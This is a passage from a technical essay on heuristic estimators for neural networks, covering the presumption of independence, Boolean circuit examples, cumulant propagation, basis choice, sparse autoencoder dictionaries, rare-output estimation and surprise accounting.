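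The doctor thinks that a patient's place in the queue makes no difference to whether he recovers, and she can defend this view without referring to language. She could be wrong. If the hospital changed its supplier after the hundredth patient and the new pills are useless, the odd predicate would have given the better prediction, and a colleague who knew about the change could tell her so.

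## Heuristic estimates of circuits under the presumption of independence

The doctor assumed that recovery does not depend on a patient's place in the queue. Mathematicians make similar assumptions about primes. A whole number picked at random up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is very hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but treating the two events as independent gives an estimated probability of 1/ln² N, and so about N/ln² N pairs of these "twin primes" up to N. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use that name for the default of estimating the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y until someone points out a relation between them.

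Such estimates are open to revision. The same reasoning predicts about N/ln² N pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

The estimate also depends on how one describes the numbers. An odd number is prime with probability about 2/ln N. Half of all numbers are odd, and x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so someone who starts from odd numbers expects N × 1/2 × (2/ln N)², or 2N/ln² N, twin primes, which is twice the first estimate. Starting from numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 gives 1.5N/ln² N, and ruling out multiples of 5 as well gives 1.41N/ln² N. As the list of small primes grows, the multiplier approaches about 1.32, which matches the correction of about 30% that Christiano and colleagues report. The estimates converge here because each description adds a true fact about divisibility.

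### Best guesses about neural networks

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that hopes to use heuristic estimates to check neural networks. Developers learn how a network behaves mainly by running it on examples, which can miss a failure that happens once in a billion runs or only on unfamiliar inputs. A formal proof that the failure never happens may be infeasible even for small networks. Interpretability researchers try to explain networks in terms people can understand, but a network may not work in a way those terms can describe. The paper proposes another option, arguments that a machine can check but that support only a best guess.

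A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a formal expression for a number and a set of arguments about it, and returns an estimate. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even without a valid proof, and further arguments can change that answer. The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a constant is that constant |
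| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | Any proof that X ≥ 0 has a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come in |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves its estimate alone |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing |
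| Presumption of independence | If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

None of the six directly requires equal estimates for two ways of writing the same number. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that an estimator that gets constants right, and so returns 2 for "2", need not return 4 for "2 · 2".

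### One function, several circuits

The 2022 paper suggests starting with Boolean circuits, which are much simpler than neural networks. Each input is 0 or 1, and each gate combines two earlier values. An XOR gate, for example, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The task is to estimate how often the final output is 1 when all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

The simplest method goes through the circuit gate by gate and treats the two inputs to each gate as independent. If they are 1 with probabilities p and q, the estimated probability that the gate outputs 1 is pq for AND, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for OR, and p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for XOR. These estimates are often sensible. For SHA-256, a circuit that scrambles its input into 256 bits, the method predicts unbiased output bits, and cryptographers would be very surprised to find a large bias.

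The paper's example has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and ends with an XOR of two AND gates that share an input. One way to wire such a circuit gives the paper's numbers as follows:

1. OR(z₁, z₂) and OR(z₂, z₃) each get an estimate of 3/4, and XOR(z₁, z₃) gets 1/2.
2. One AND gate combines the first OR with the XOR, and the other combines the second OR with the same XOR. Each gets 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.
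3. The final XOR gets (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47.

The true value is 2/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when the inputs are 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1. The estimates are correct until the last step. Because the two AND gates share an input, they are both 1 for two of the eight input combinations, but if they were independent, the probability of this would be only 9/64.

The circuit outputs 1 exactly when z₁ and z₃ differ and z₂ is 0, so the same function can be written more simply as XOR(z₁, z₃) AND NOT z₂. For this form, the gate-by-gate method gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is exact. The next table adds other ways to write the function.

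| Circuit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| XOR of two AND gates | 0.469 |
| XOR(z₁, z₃) AND NOT z₂ | 0.250 |
| "Only z₁ is 1" OR "only z₃ is 1" | 0.234 |
| The second circuit AND a copy of itself | 0.063 |
| The second circuit OR a copy of itself | 0.438 |

With enough copies, the estimate can come as close to 0 or 1 as anyone likes, although the function never changes.

This differs from the earlier cases of representation dependence. Two people who chose different colour words could both be reasonable, because their evidence didn't show which of them was right. Here the problem makes the eight input combinations equally probable, so 1/4 is correct and the other estimates are mistakes. Anyone can check eight combinations, but 300 inputs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a person with only the estimates would have no easy way to tell which circuit's estimate to trust.

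### Invariance on request

Linearity and respect for proofs partly remedy representation dependence. A proof that two expressions X and Y are equal also proves that X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0. Given this proof, an estimator that respects proofs must estimate both differences to be at least 0. By linearity, neither X nor Y can then have the lower estimate, so their estimates are equal and stay equal whatever other arguments the estimator is given.

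The three-input circuit can be simplified by a short algebraic proof. Two AND gates with a shared input can be merged into one, which turns the circuit into the XOR of the two ORs, ANDed with XOR(z₁, z₃). The two ORs differ exactly when z₂ is 0 and z₁ and z₃ differ, so the circuit equals its simpler version. An estimator that receives this proof must give both versions the same estimate, but the proof doesn't determine whether that estimate should be 0.25, 0.47 or something else. Listing all eight cases would prove that the value is 1/4, but listing every case for a large circuit is the exhaustive calculation the estimator is supposed to avoid.

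So the estimator is invariant only under rewritings for which someone has supplied a proof. Its default estimate still depends on form, and some equalities may have no short proof. The estimate also depends on which arguments are supplied. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, even if B and C are both −1, so that the sum is −1. Christiano and colleagues accept that even valid arguments can make an estimate worse, and that someone who picks them to mislead will usually succeed.

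### Could an estimator ignore all rewriting?

Halpern and Koller proved that a representation-independent procedure that starts only from facts can conclude little more than those facts entail. Neither paper on heuristic estimators discusses this theorem, which does not rule out an estimator that gives the same estimate however a circuit is written. Halpern and Koller's procedures choose among the many probability distributions that fit the evidence. But when a circuit's inputs are equally probable, its output has one exact probability. Counting the inputs that make the circuit output 1 gives that probability however the circuit is written. The evidence therefore determines the answer, but the estimator does not have time to do the full count.

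Their result about default independence has a closer parallel. Suppose f and g are circuits for the same function, written so differently that nobody has noticed. An estimator whose estimates don't depend on how a circuit is written must give the same number α to f, g and "f AND g", since all three compute the same function. But under the presumption of independence, the estimate for "f AND g" is α × α, so α² = α and α must be 0 or 1. It would be fair not to presume independence for circuits so obviously related, but the estimator would then have to recognise the relation without an argument, however well someone had disguised it.

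This is probably too much to ask of a fast algorithm. A circuit is satisfiable if at least one input makes it output 1. Suppose an estimator needs no arguments and has three properties:

- it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size;
- it gives the same estimate to all circuits that compute the same function;
- it gives 0 to the constant 0, and never gives 0 to a satisfiable circuit.

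Every unsatisfiable circuit computes the same function as the constant 0, so the estimator gives it 0, and it gives every satisfiable circuit some other number. Running the estimator would therefore show whether a circuit is satisfiable. A polynomial-time test for satisfiability would prove that P = NP, and most computer scientists think no such test exists.

Any two of the three properties are easy to get.

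| Method | Polynomial time | Ignores rewriting | Gives 0 only to unsatisfiable circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Try a small, fixed sample of inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimate gate by gate | Yes | No | Yes |

The third property isn't among the paper's six, but it matters when failures are rare. A sample with no failures gives an estimate of 0, even if a failure is possible.

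Sampling uses only a circuit's outputs, so its estimate doesn't change when the circuit is rewritten to compute the same function, even if the rewrite deliberately scrambles the design. Christiano and colleagues see this as a weakness because sampling can't show why the output is usually 1 or usually 0. They want an estimator that works from the circuit's structure, and such an estimator can hardly avoid depending on how the circuit is built.

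### Properties that are hard to combine

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their method, cumulant propagation, has all but respect for proofs, which it lacks because it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

The paper illustrates the problem with three quantities, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, but the covariance of X with Z is unknown. If we presume it is 0, we estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, which is impossible. The maximum entropy distribution instead makes the unknown covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a possible value of 0.42. This method doesn't always work when the known facts go beyond means and covariances. In some cases there is no maximum entropy distribution, and in others there is one but the paper offers no fast way to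 approximate what it implies.

According to Christiano and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) presents a later estimator for Boolean circuits that is linear and respects proofs. The algorithm lists the constraints that these two properties place on its estimates and uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy them. However, uninformative arguments can change its estimates, so it lacks another of the six properties.

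The 2024 paper also proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that the next argument will raise its estimate from 90 to 95, its estimate should already be 95. An estimator could meet this requirement trivially by treating questions about its own future estimates as a special case. The paper therefore gives a more concrete version, called accuracy, which requires errors to average zero over a specified distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with the estimates being combined.

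This is hard to reconcile with respect for proofs, as the permanent of a square grid of numbers shows. To calculate the permanent, we pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the entries, repeat this for every possible choice, and add up the products. Applying the presumption of independence to three ways of writing this sum gives three estimates. For a 3 × 3 grid, they are six times the product of the row averages, six times the product of the column averages, and six times the cube of the overall average. If the grid has a 9 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, the permanent is 0 and the estimates are 0, 0 and 6.

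Linear regression can combine the three estimates into one that is accurate for grids of independent, normally distributed entries. But it gives about −1.8 for the grid with the 9, and a grid without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the third gives 0 for this grid and never gives a negative number for grids without negative entries, but this method isn't accurate in the paper's sense. Christiano and colleagues found no natural method that is accurate and also avoids negative estimates for such grids, though they allow that an artificial one may exist. For a related problem, they proved that finding the regression weights for just two estimates can be at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy a circuit.

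They eventually gave up on accuracy as a requirement, partly because the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary. Choosing a prior poses much the same difficulty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) studies a case where the problem supplies the distribution, because the network's weights are random. Its method can beat sampling there, but the guarantees don't extend to trained networks.

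Wu and colleagues also conjecture that reasoning about structure can match any estimation method, including sampling, and suggest Boolean circuits as one place to study this. The conjecture assumes that the estimator knows how any parameters were trained or selected. Similar knowledge would help with rewritten circuits, because someone who knew that a circuit contained added copies of itself could remove them before estimating.

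## Changing the basis of a neural network's activations

We can rewrite a neural network without changing what it computes by measuring its activity along different axes. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron. Two activations locate a point in a plane, and 512 locate a point in 512-dimensional space. The axes we measure along form a basis. Turning them changes the numbers without moving the point.

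Since turning the axes can also make independent coordinates dependent, an estimate that presumes independence can change with them.

### Two neurons

Suppose the activations a and b of two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1 over all inputs, and their correlation is r. The mean of ab is then r, but someone who presumes that a and b are independent will estimate it as 0.

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the coordinates are

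s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2.

The variances of s and d are 1 + r and 1 − r. Since ab = (s² − d²)/2, someone who knows these variances and assumes that s and d are uncorrelated will correctly estimate the average of ab as r. The assumption is also true, because the average of sd is half the difference between the variances of a and b, which is 0.

If the axes turn by another angle θ, the same presumption gives an estimate of r sin²(2θ). The table shows this estimate for r = 0.6.

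| Angle of the axes | Variances along the axes | Estimate of the average of ab |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 15° | 1.30 and 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 30° | 1.52 and 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 45° | 1.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 |

Every row uses two variances and assumes zero correlation. The diagonal axes do best only because of how these two neurons behave. If a and b were uncorrelated, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the original axes would be the right ones. Someone who assumed that the diagonal coordinates were independent would then wrongly conclude that a and b have equal variance.

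### From one layer to the next

In a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of network, each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022, summarizes the activations' distribution by its cumulants and passes them through these steps without running the network on any input. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from one. The user picks a highest order, K, and mostly ignores the orders above it.

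Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, describes the case K = 2, called covariance propagation:

1. Start with the means and covariances of the input.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each ReLU, calculate the new means and covariances as if the incoming activations were Gaussian. The results of a ReLU are not Gaussian, so replace them with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances.
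4. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the mean of the output.

The second step favours no basis. If a matrix Q rotates the activations, Σ becomes QΣQᵀ, and the next layer's weights have to become WQᵀ to compensate. The new covariance matrix is then

(WQᵀ)(QΣQᵀ)(WQᵀ)ᵀ = WΣWᵀ,

as before, because QᵀQ leaves every vector unchanged. Higher-order cumulants follow the same pattern, so anyone who keeps all the cumulants of a given order gets the same results from the weight matrices in every basis.

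A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs of neurons and about 2.8 million triples, so keeping statistics for all of them takes a lot of computation. Keeping only the variances and assuming that the covariances are 0 takes less, but it makes the result depend on the basis. Suppose each of the 256 activations has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their sum is 6,784, but ignoring the covariances gives an estimate of 256. If the basis is rotated so that one axis points in the direction of the sum, the variance is 26.5 along that axis and 0.9 along each of the others. The covariances in this basis are all 0, so ignoring them gives the correct variance for the sum.

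The nonlinear step also depends on the basis, but for a different reason. ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Along the diagonal axes, the same point has coordinates 0 and √2, which ReLU would leave unchanged because neither is negative. Anyone who works in another basis therefore has to convert back to the neurons' own axes before each ReLU. The network itself applies ReLU only along those axes, so this requirement isn't a flaw in the estimator. But the activations may not be nearly independent along the axes that suit the ReLU.

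The estimate can also depend on how the ReLU step is written. The exact covariance of two ReLU outputs has no simple formula. Gabriel Wu considers applying ReLU to one neuron at a time and fitting a new Gaussian after each one. Splitting the step this way leaves the network's function unchanged, but he expects it to give less accurate estimates. For two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6, it gives an output covariance of 0.150 instead of the correct 0.180.

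### Networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons in which every layer has n neurons and every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over Gaussian inputs, given its weights.

To get covariances through the nonlinear step, they use a series in powers of the incoming covariance. For ReLU and two inputs with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation r, it begins

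r/4 + r²/(4π) + …

Two different neurons in a random network of width n typically have a correlation r on the order of 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256, so the later terms are tiny. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so r = 1 and the later terms matter.

| | First term only | Exact | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons with a correlation of 1/16 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | 2% |
| One neuron with itself | 0.250 | 0.341 | 27% |

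The first error shrinks as the network gets wider, but the second doesn't. The same is true of higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues therefore expand powers of the nonlinear function separately, which makes the variances exact for Gaussian inputs. When K is odd, they also track one extra number, which for K = 1 is the sum of all the variances. This sum is the same in every basis. When they removed these two adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

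With the adjustments, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², random sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network, each taking about n² operations, for a total of order n²/ε². The basic version of cumulant propagation takes a similar number of operations, but storing the cumulants more compactly reduces this to order n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n². The proofs cover networks of fixed depth whose nonlinear functions are polynomials, and the experiments use ReLU.

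For networks of width 256, the compact versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K was 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

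Cumulant propagation does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it with K = 3 to estimate how often a final neuron's input exceeded 3, which took about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times. With that much arithmetic, sampling is worse than guessing 0 when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

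A matrix of independent Gaussian weights has the same distribution after any rotation, so no basis chosen without looking at the weights is better on average than another. The ReLU requires the neurons' own axes, and with these random weights they are as good as any others for presuming that the inputs to the ReLUs are nearly uncorrelated. Training changes the weights together to suit a task, so the axes the ReLU requires may no longer be good ones for that presumption.

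The Alignment Research Center calls random networks the "base case" and expects trained ones to be much harder. In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants may become important, so the estimator would need "advice" about which ones to track, updated at every training step. One idea is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, but the organisation doubts that this will work exactly as stated.

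Any such advice depends on the basis. In the example with 256 neurons, someone using the neurons' axes would need advice about 32,640 covariances, while someone using the better axes would only need to know the direction of one of them.

### Axes left over from training

Modern language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its results to it. There is no obvious reason to prefer any particular axes for this vector. *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams* explains that if we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the model should compute the same function.

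Trained transformers nevertheless have special axes, along which activations have different statistics than along random directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively traced these axes to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. They ruled out two other possible causes, a standard rescaling operation called layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports their conclusion by reporting that the special axes did not appear in a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent on random batches instead of Adam.

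So a choice that doesn't change what the network can compute still affects which network results from training. The resulting axes are a real feature of the trained model, but they aren't necessarily good axes for an estimator, because a coordinate can have unusually large values and still be strongly correlated with the others.

### Dictionaries of features

Interpretability researchers often look for a better set of directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to recognisable topics or phrases. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions, so the same vector can be written in many ways, and the requirement to use only a few directions is supposed to pick out one of them.

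In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dictionaries find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstructions, so the smaller one had been missing information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar.

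They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the larger dictionaries. Its 2,304 directions, used about four at a time, accounted for 55% of the variation among the original ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people and "German". Many features in large dictionaries therefore seem to be combinations of simpler ones.

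Leask and colleagues explain this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, such as "blue square", because it can then describe each object with one feature instead of two. Carnap had a similar choice between predicates and atoms. If blue things are usually square, the larger dictionary captures this in the frequency of "blue square", while someone using the smaller one has to track a correlation between "blue" and "square". But training for sparsity doesn't necessarily make features independent. The nine features exclude one another, so presuming them independent would also be a mistake. If each is active for a ninth of objects, independence would imply that no feature is active for about 35% of objects, although every object has a colour and a shape.

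Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if both pointed in nearly the same direction. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared only 42% of their features. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the shared fraction was 30%. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not just noise.

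Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule.

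Most of the disagreement Gerasimov and colleagues found between runs seems to be about the choice of basis. The unstable features differ from run to run but together cover much the same region of the activation space. To test this explanation, the team made artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic, and nearly every run recovered them. The other 20 all lay in one plane. The runs found the plane, but the directions they found within it varied, and a feature there had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

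Removing unstable features damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Unstable features therefore matter little on average, but this is less reassuring when estimating rare failures, because a rare failure might depend on a rare feature. Unstable features are active for about 0.18% of tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

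Some training methods make dictionaries more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older type of sparse autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports more agreement between runs on a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. It also reports that a rival method seemed stable because every run started with the same weights. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is the only good one.

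### A basis chosen for the question

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose a new direction for each question. They asked how often a particular token would be the top prediction of small transformers with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4 billion runs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

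Quadratic logit decomposition works on the 512 activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits each activation vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,000 real vectors yield about 4 billion artificial ones. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) compares this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle and inferring that blue triangles and red circles might also exist. A sorting trick avoids checking every combination individually.

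Before choosing the direction, Wu and Hilton "whiten" the activations. They find a matrix A such that AAᵀ is the covariance matrix Σ, and replace each activation vector v with

u = A⁻¹(v − μ),

where μ is the mean. The coordinates of u are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. But this doesn't determine the axes. If Q is any rotation, then

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ = Σ,

so AQ would have served just as well as A. The coordinates of u are uncorrelated along every set of perpendicular axes. In the example with two neurons, the unequal variances 1 + r and 1 − r revealed the diagonal axes, but whitening makes all the variances equal and removes this clue.

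For a Gaussian distribution the remaining choice doesn't matter, because uncorrelated coordinates are then independent. For other distributions it can matter a lot, as it did for the point that is equally likely to be anywhere in a square. If the square is scaled so that the coordinates along its sides have a variance of 1, the coordinates along its diagonals are also uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Each diagonal coordinate exceeds 1.5 with a probability of about 7.5%, so someone who assumes they are independent will estimate a probability of about 0.6% that both do. The true probability is 0, because such a point would be outside the square, and someone who assumes that the coordinates along the sides are independent will get this answer.

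Higher-order cumulants could help choose the rotation, since they distinguish the sides of the square from its diagonals. But a real network's activations may not be independent along any set of axes.

Wu and Hilton choose the direction based on the question. They use the shortest whitened vector that makes the target token the model's top choice. If we rotate the whitened axes, this vector rotates with them, so the estimate is the same for every choice of A. Rotating or stretching the original activations would not change the estimate either. But each target token gets its own direction and its own presumption of independence, so the estimates for all the tokens need not add up to 1. Bernardo's priors, which also depend on the question, have a similar drawback.

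The choice of direction also depends partly on efficiency. The method improves most on ordinary sampling when both parts contribute about equally to the rare output, but a direction that balances them may not make them independent. Wu and Hilton tried several directions before choosing this one.

The next table gives each method's average loss, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. Importance sampling samples more of the inputs that make the target token more likely, then corrects for this bias.

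| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the gap between the target's score and the top score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Better of two importance-sampling methods | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A single presumption of independence, applied in a well-chosen direction, clearly improves on guessing. But when Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs, it stopped improving before it performed as well as importance sampling. They attribute this to the presumption rather than to an uneven split between the two parts, because the effect of an uneven split would shrink with more runs.

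Learning a whole basis would allow more such presumptions, but a basis takes a lot of information to describe. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles. Together with the 512 variances along the new axes, this makes 131,328 numbers, the same as the number of variances and covariances of the original activations. Learning the uncorrelated axes of one layer therefore doesn't reduce the number of quantities to keep track of. A learned basis shortens the overall description only if the basis itself has a short description, as the direction of the sum did for the 256 neurons, or if it also helps with other layers or with higher-order cumulants. Whether it is worth using then depends on how many bits we count for describing it.

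## Counting surprise in explanations of a network's behaviour

A better basis is worth describing if it makes a network's behaviour less puzzling by more bits than the description costs. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposed a way to do this sum. Surprise accounting scores an explanation in two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

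An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. An explanation's score is the sum of two parts, and lower scores are better. The first part adds up the surprise of everything that had to be true of the network for the explanation to fit it. The second part measures how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation available, but an explanation of how a network generalises should take fewer bits than a table of the network's answers.

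### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Jacob Hilton illustrated the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs. In the upper half, seven AND or OR gates combine the inputs in pairs until one value is left. Seven gates in the lower half do the same with those eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. NOT gates sit on some of the connections in no obvious pattern, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations.

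Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row. Three observations reduce the surprise:

1. The last gate is an OR, when it could have been an AND. This costs 1 bit. An OR outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so each of the 256 outputs now has a surprise of only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.
2. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each connection in the upper half has a counterpart in the lower half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one of the two has a NOT, and everywhere else both have one or neither does. This costs 15 bits, one for each pair, including the two connections to the last gate. Values at counterpart connections now tend to differ. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and halves at each of the three layers of gates, because a gate and its counterpart have an even chance of being the same type. The last gate therefore outputs TRUE with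 probability 0.78125.
3. Wherever the upper half has an AND, the lower half has an OR, and vice versa. This costs 7 more bits. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the lower half always gives the opposite answer to the upper half. One of them is always TRUE, and so is the output.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
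| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR and the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The complete pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton had generated the upper half of the circuit at random, copied it and negated the copy, so the complete pattern matches what he did. The pattern also compresses the circuit. Specifying the 15 gates and whether there is a NOT at each of 30 places takes 45 bits, but knowing the pattern reduces this to 22, a saving of 23.

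### The price of a gate

The OR adds 1 bit of surprise only because Hilton assumed that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. He also gave each connection an even chance of having a NOT. The alternatives someone considers, together with their probabilities, make up a reference class.

We could instead assume that each gate is equally likely to be any of the sixteen possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs. Separate NOT gates are then unnecessary, because an AND with a NOT on one input is another of the sixteen functions. Each of the seven lower gates has to be one particular function, which adds 4 bits of surprise. The last gate has to output TRUE whenever its inputs differ. Four of the sixteen functions do this, so the last gate adds 2 bits. The total for the same explanation of the same circuit is now 7 × 4 + 2 = 30 bits.

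The total also depends on how precisely we state the pattern. If a lower gate gave the same answer as its counterpart instead of the opposite, a later NOT could correct this. The pattern therefore only needs each lower gate to either always agree or always disagree with its counterpart, and the last gate to be an OR that receives opposite values. In Hilton's reference class, a lower gate and its two possible NOTs have eight versions, two of which fit, so each lower gate adds 2 bits. The last gate adds 1 bit for being an OR and 1 for receiving opposite values, for a total of 16 bits.

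| Pattern | AND or OR, with separate NOTs | Any of sixteen functions |
|---|---|---|
| Every lower gate gives the opposite answer | 23 | 30 |
| Every lower gate always agrees or always disagrees | 16 | 23 |

The exact pattern compresses the circuit further, but the looser one is enough to explain why the output is always TRUE. Hilton had acknowledged that his construction might be redundant in some way.

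All four of these totals are far below 107 bits, so the complete pattern is clearly the best of Hilton's explanations. The order of the two middle ones is much less certain, because they differ by less than a tenth of a bit. If each connection had a NOT with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2, the pattern of NOTs would take 15.30 bits to describe and the total would rise from 107.17 to 107.47, which is worse than noticing only the OR. But if the circuit had a ninth input that affected nothing, there would be 512 combinations to explain, and the total with the pattern of NOTs would be about 15 bits lower than the total with only the OR. A neural network with continuous inputs has no built-in number of cases, so someone has to decide how many to count.

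Hilton acknowledged that his reference class was somewhat arbitrary, and called this one obstacle to formalising surprise accounting. He wanted to allow explanations that use other reference classes, combine several, or rely on subjective ones that don't correspond to any precise prior.

He also compared the method with minimum description length. The two share a basic idea, but a statistician uses description length to choose a model for some data. Given 256 TRUEs, she would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, which doesn't explain why Hilton's circuit always outputs TRUE. Still, the reference class plays much the same role in his method as the programming language does in measuring program length. The theorem that program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant helps little here, because the constant could easily exceed 23 bits.

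In 2024 Hilton said that a paper on these issues was in preparation, although the main issue was unresolved. That paper doesn't seem to have appeared. The paper that Christiano and colleagues published that October is about whether estimators can predict their own errors, and none of the recent posts on the Alignment Research Center's website is mainly about reference classes.

### Three measures of surprise

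An explanation of a neural network may consist of correlations between activations instead of facts about gates. Researchers have considered three ways to measure how surprising such an explanation is:

- description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down for the estimator;
- information gain, the extent to which the explanation makes the network's actual internal values more probable than they were under the presumption of independence;
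- computational cost, the amount of work the estimator does when it uses the explanation.

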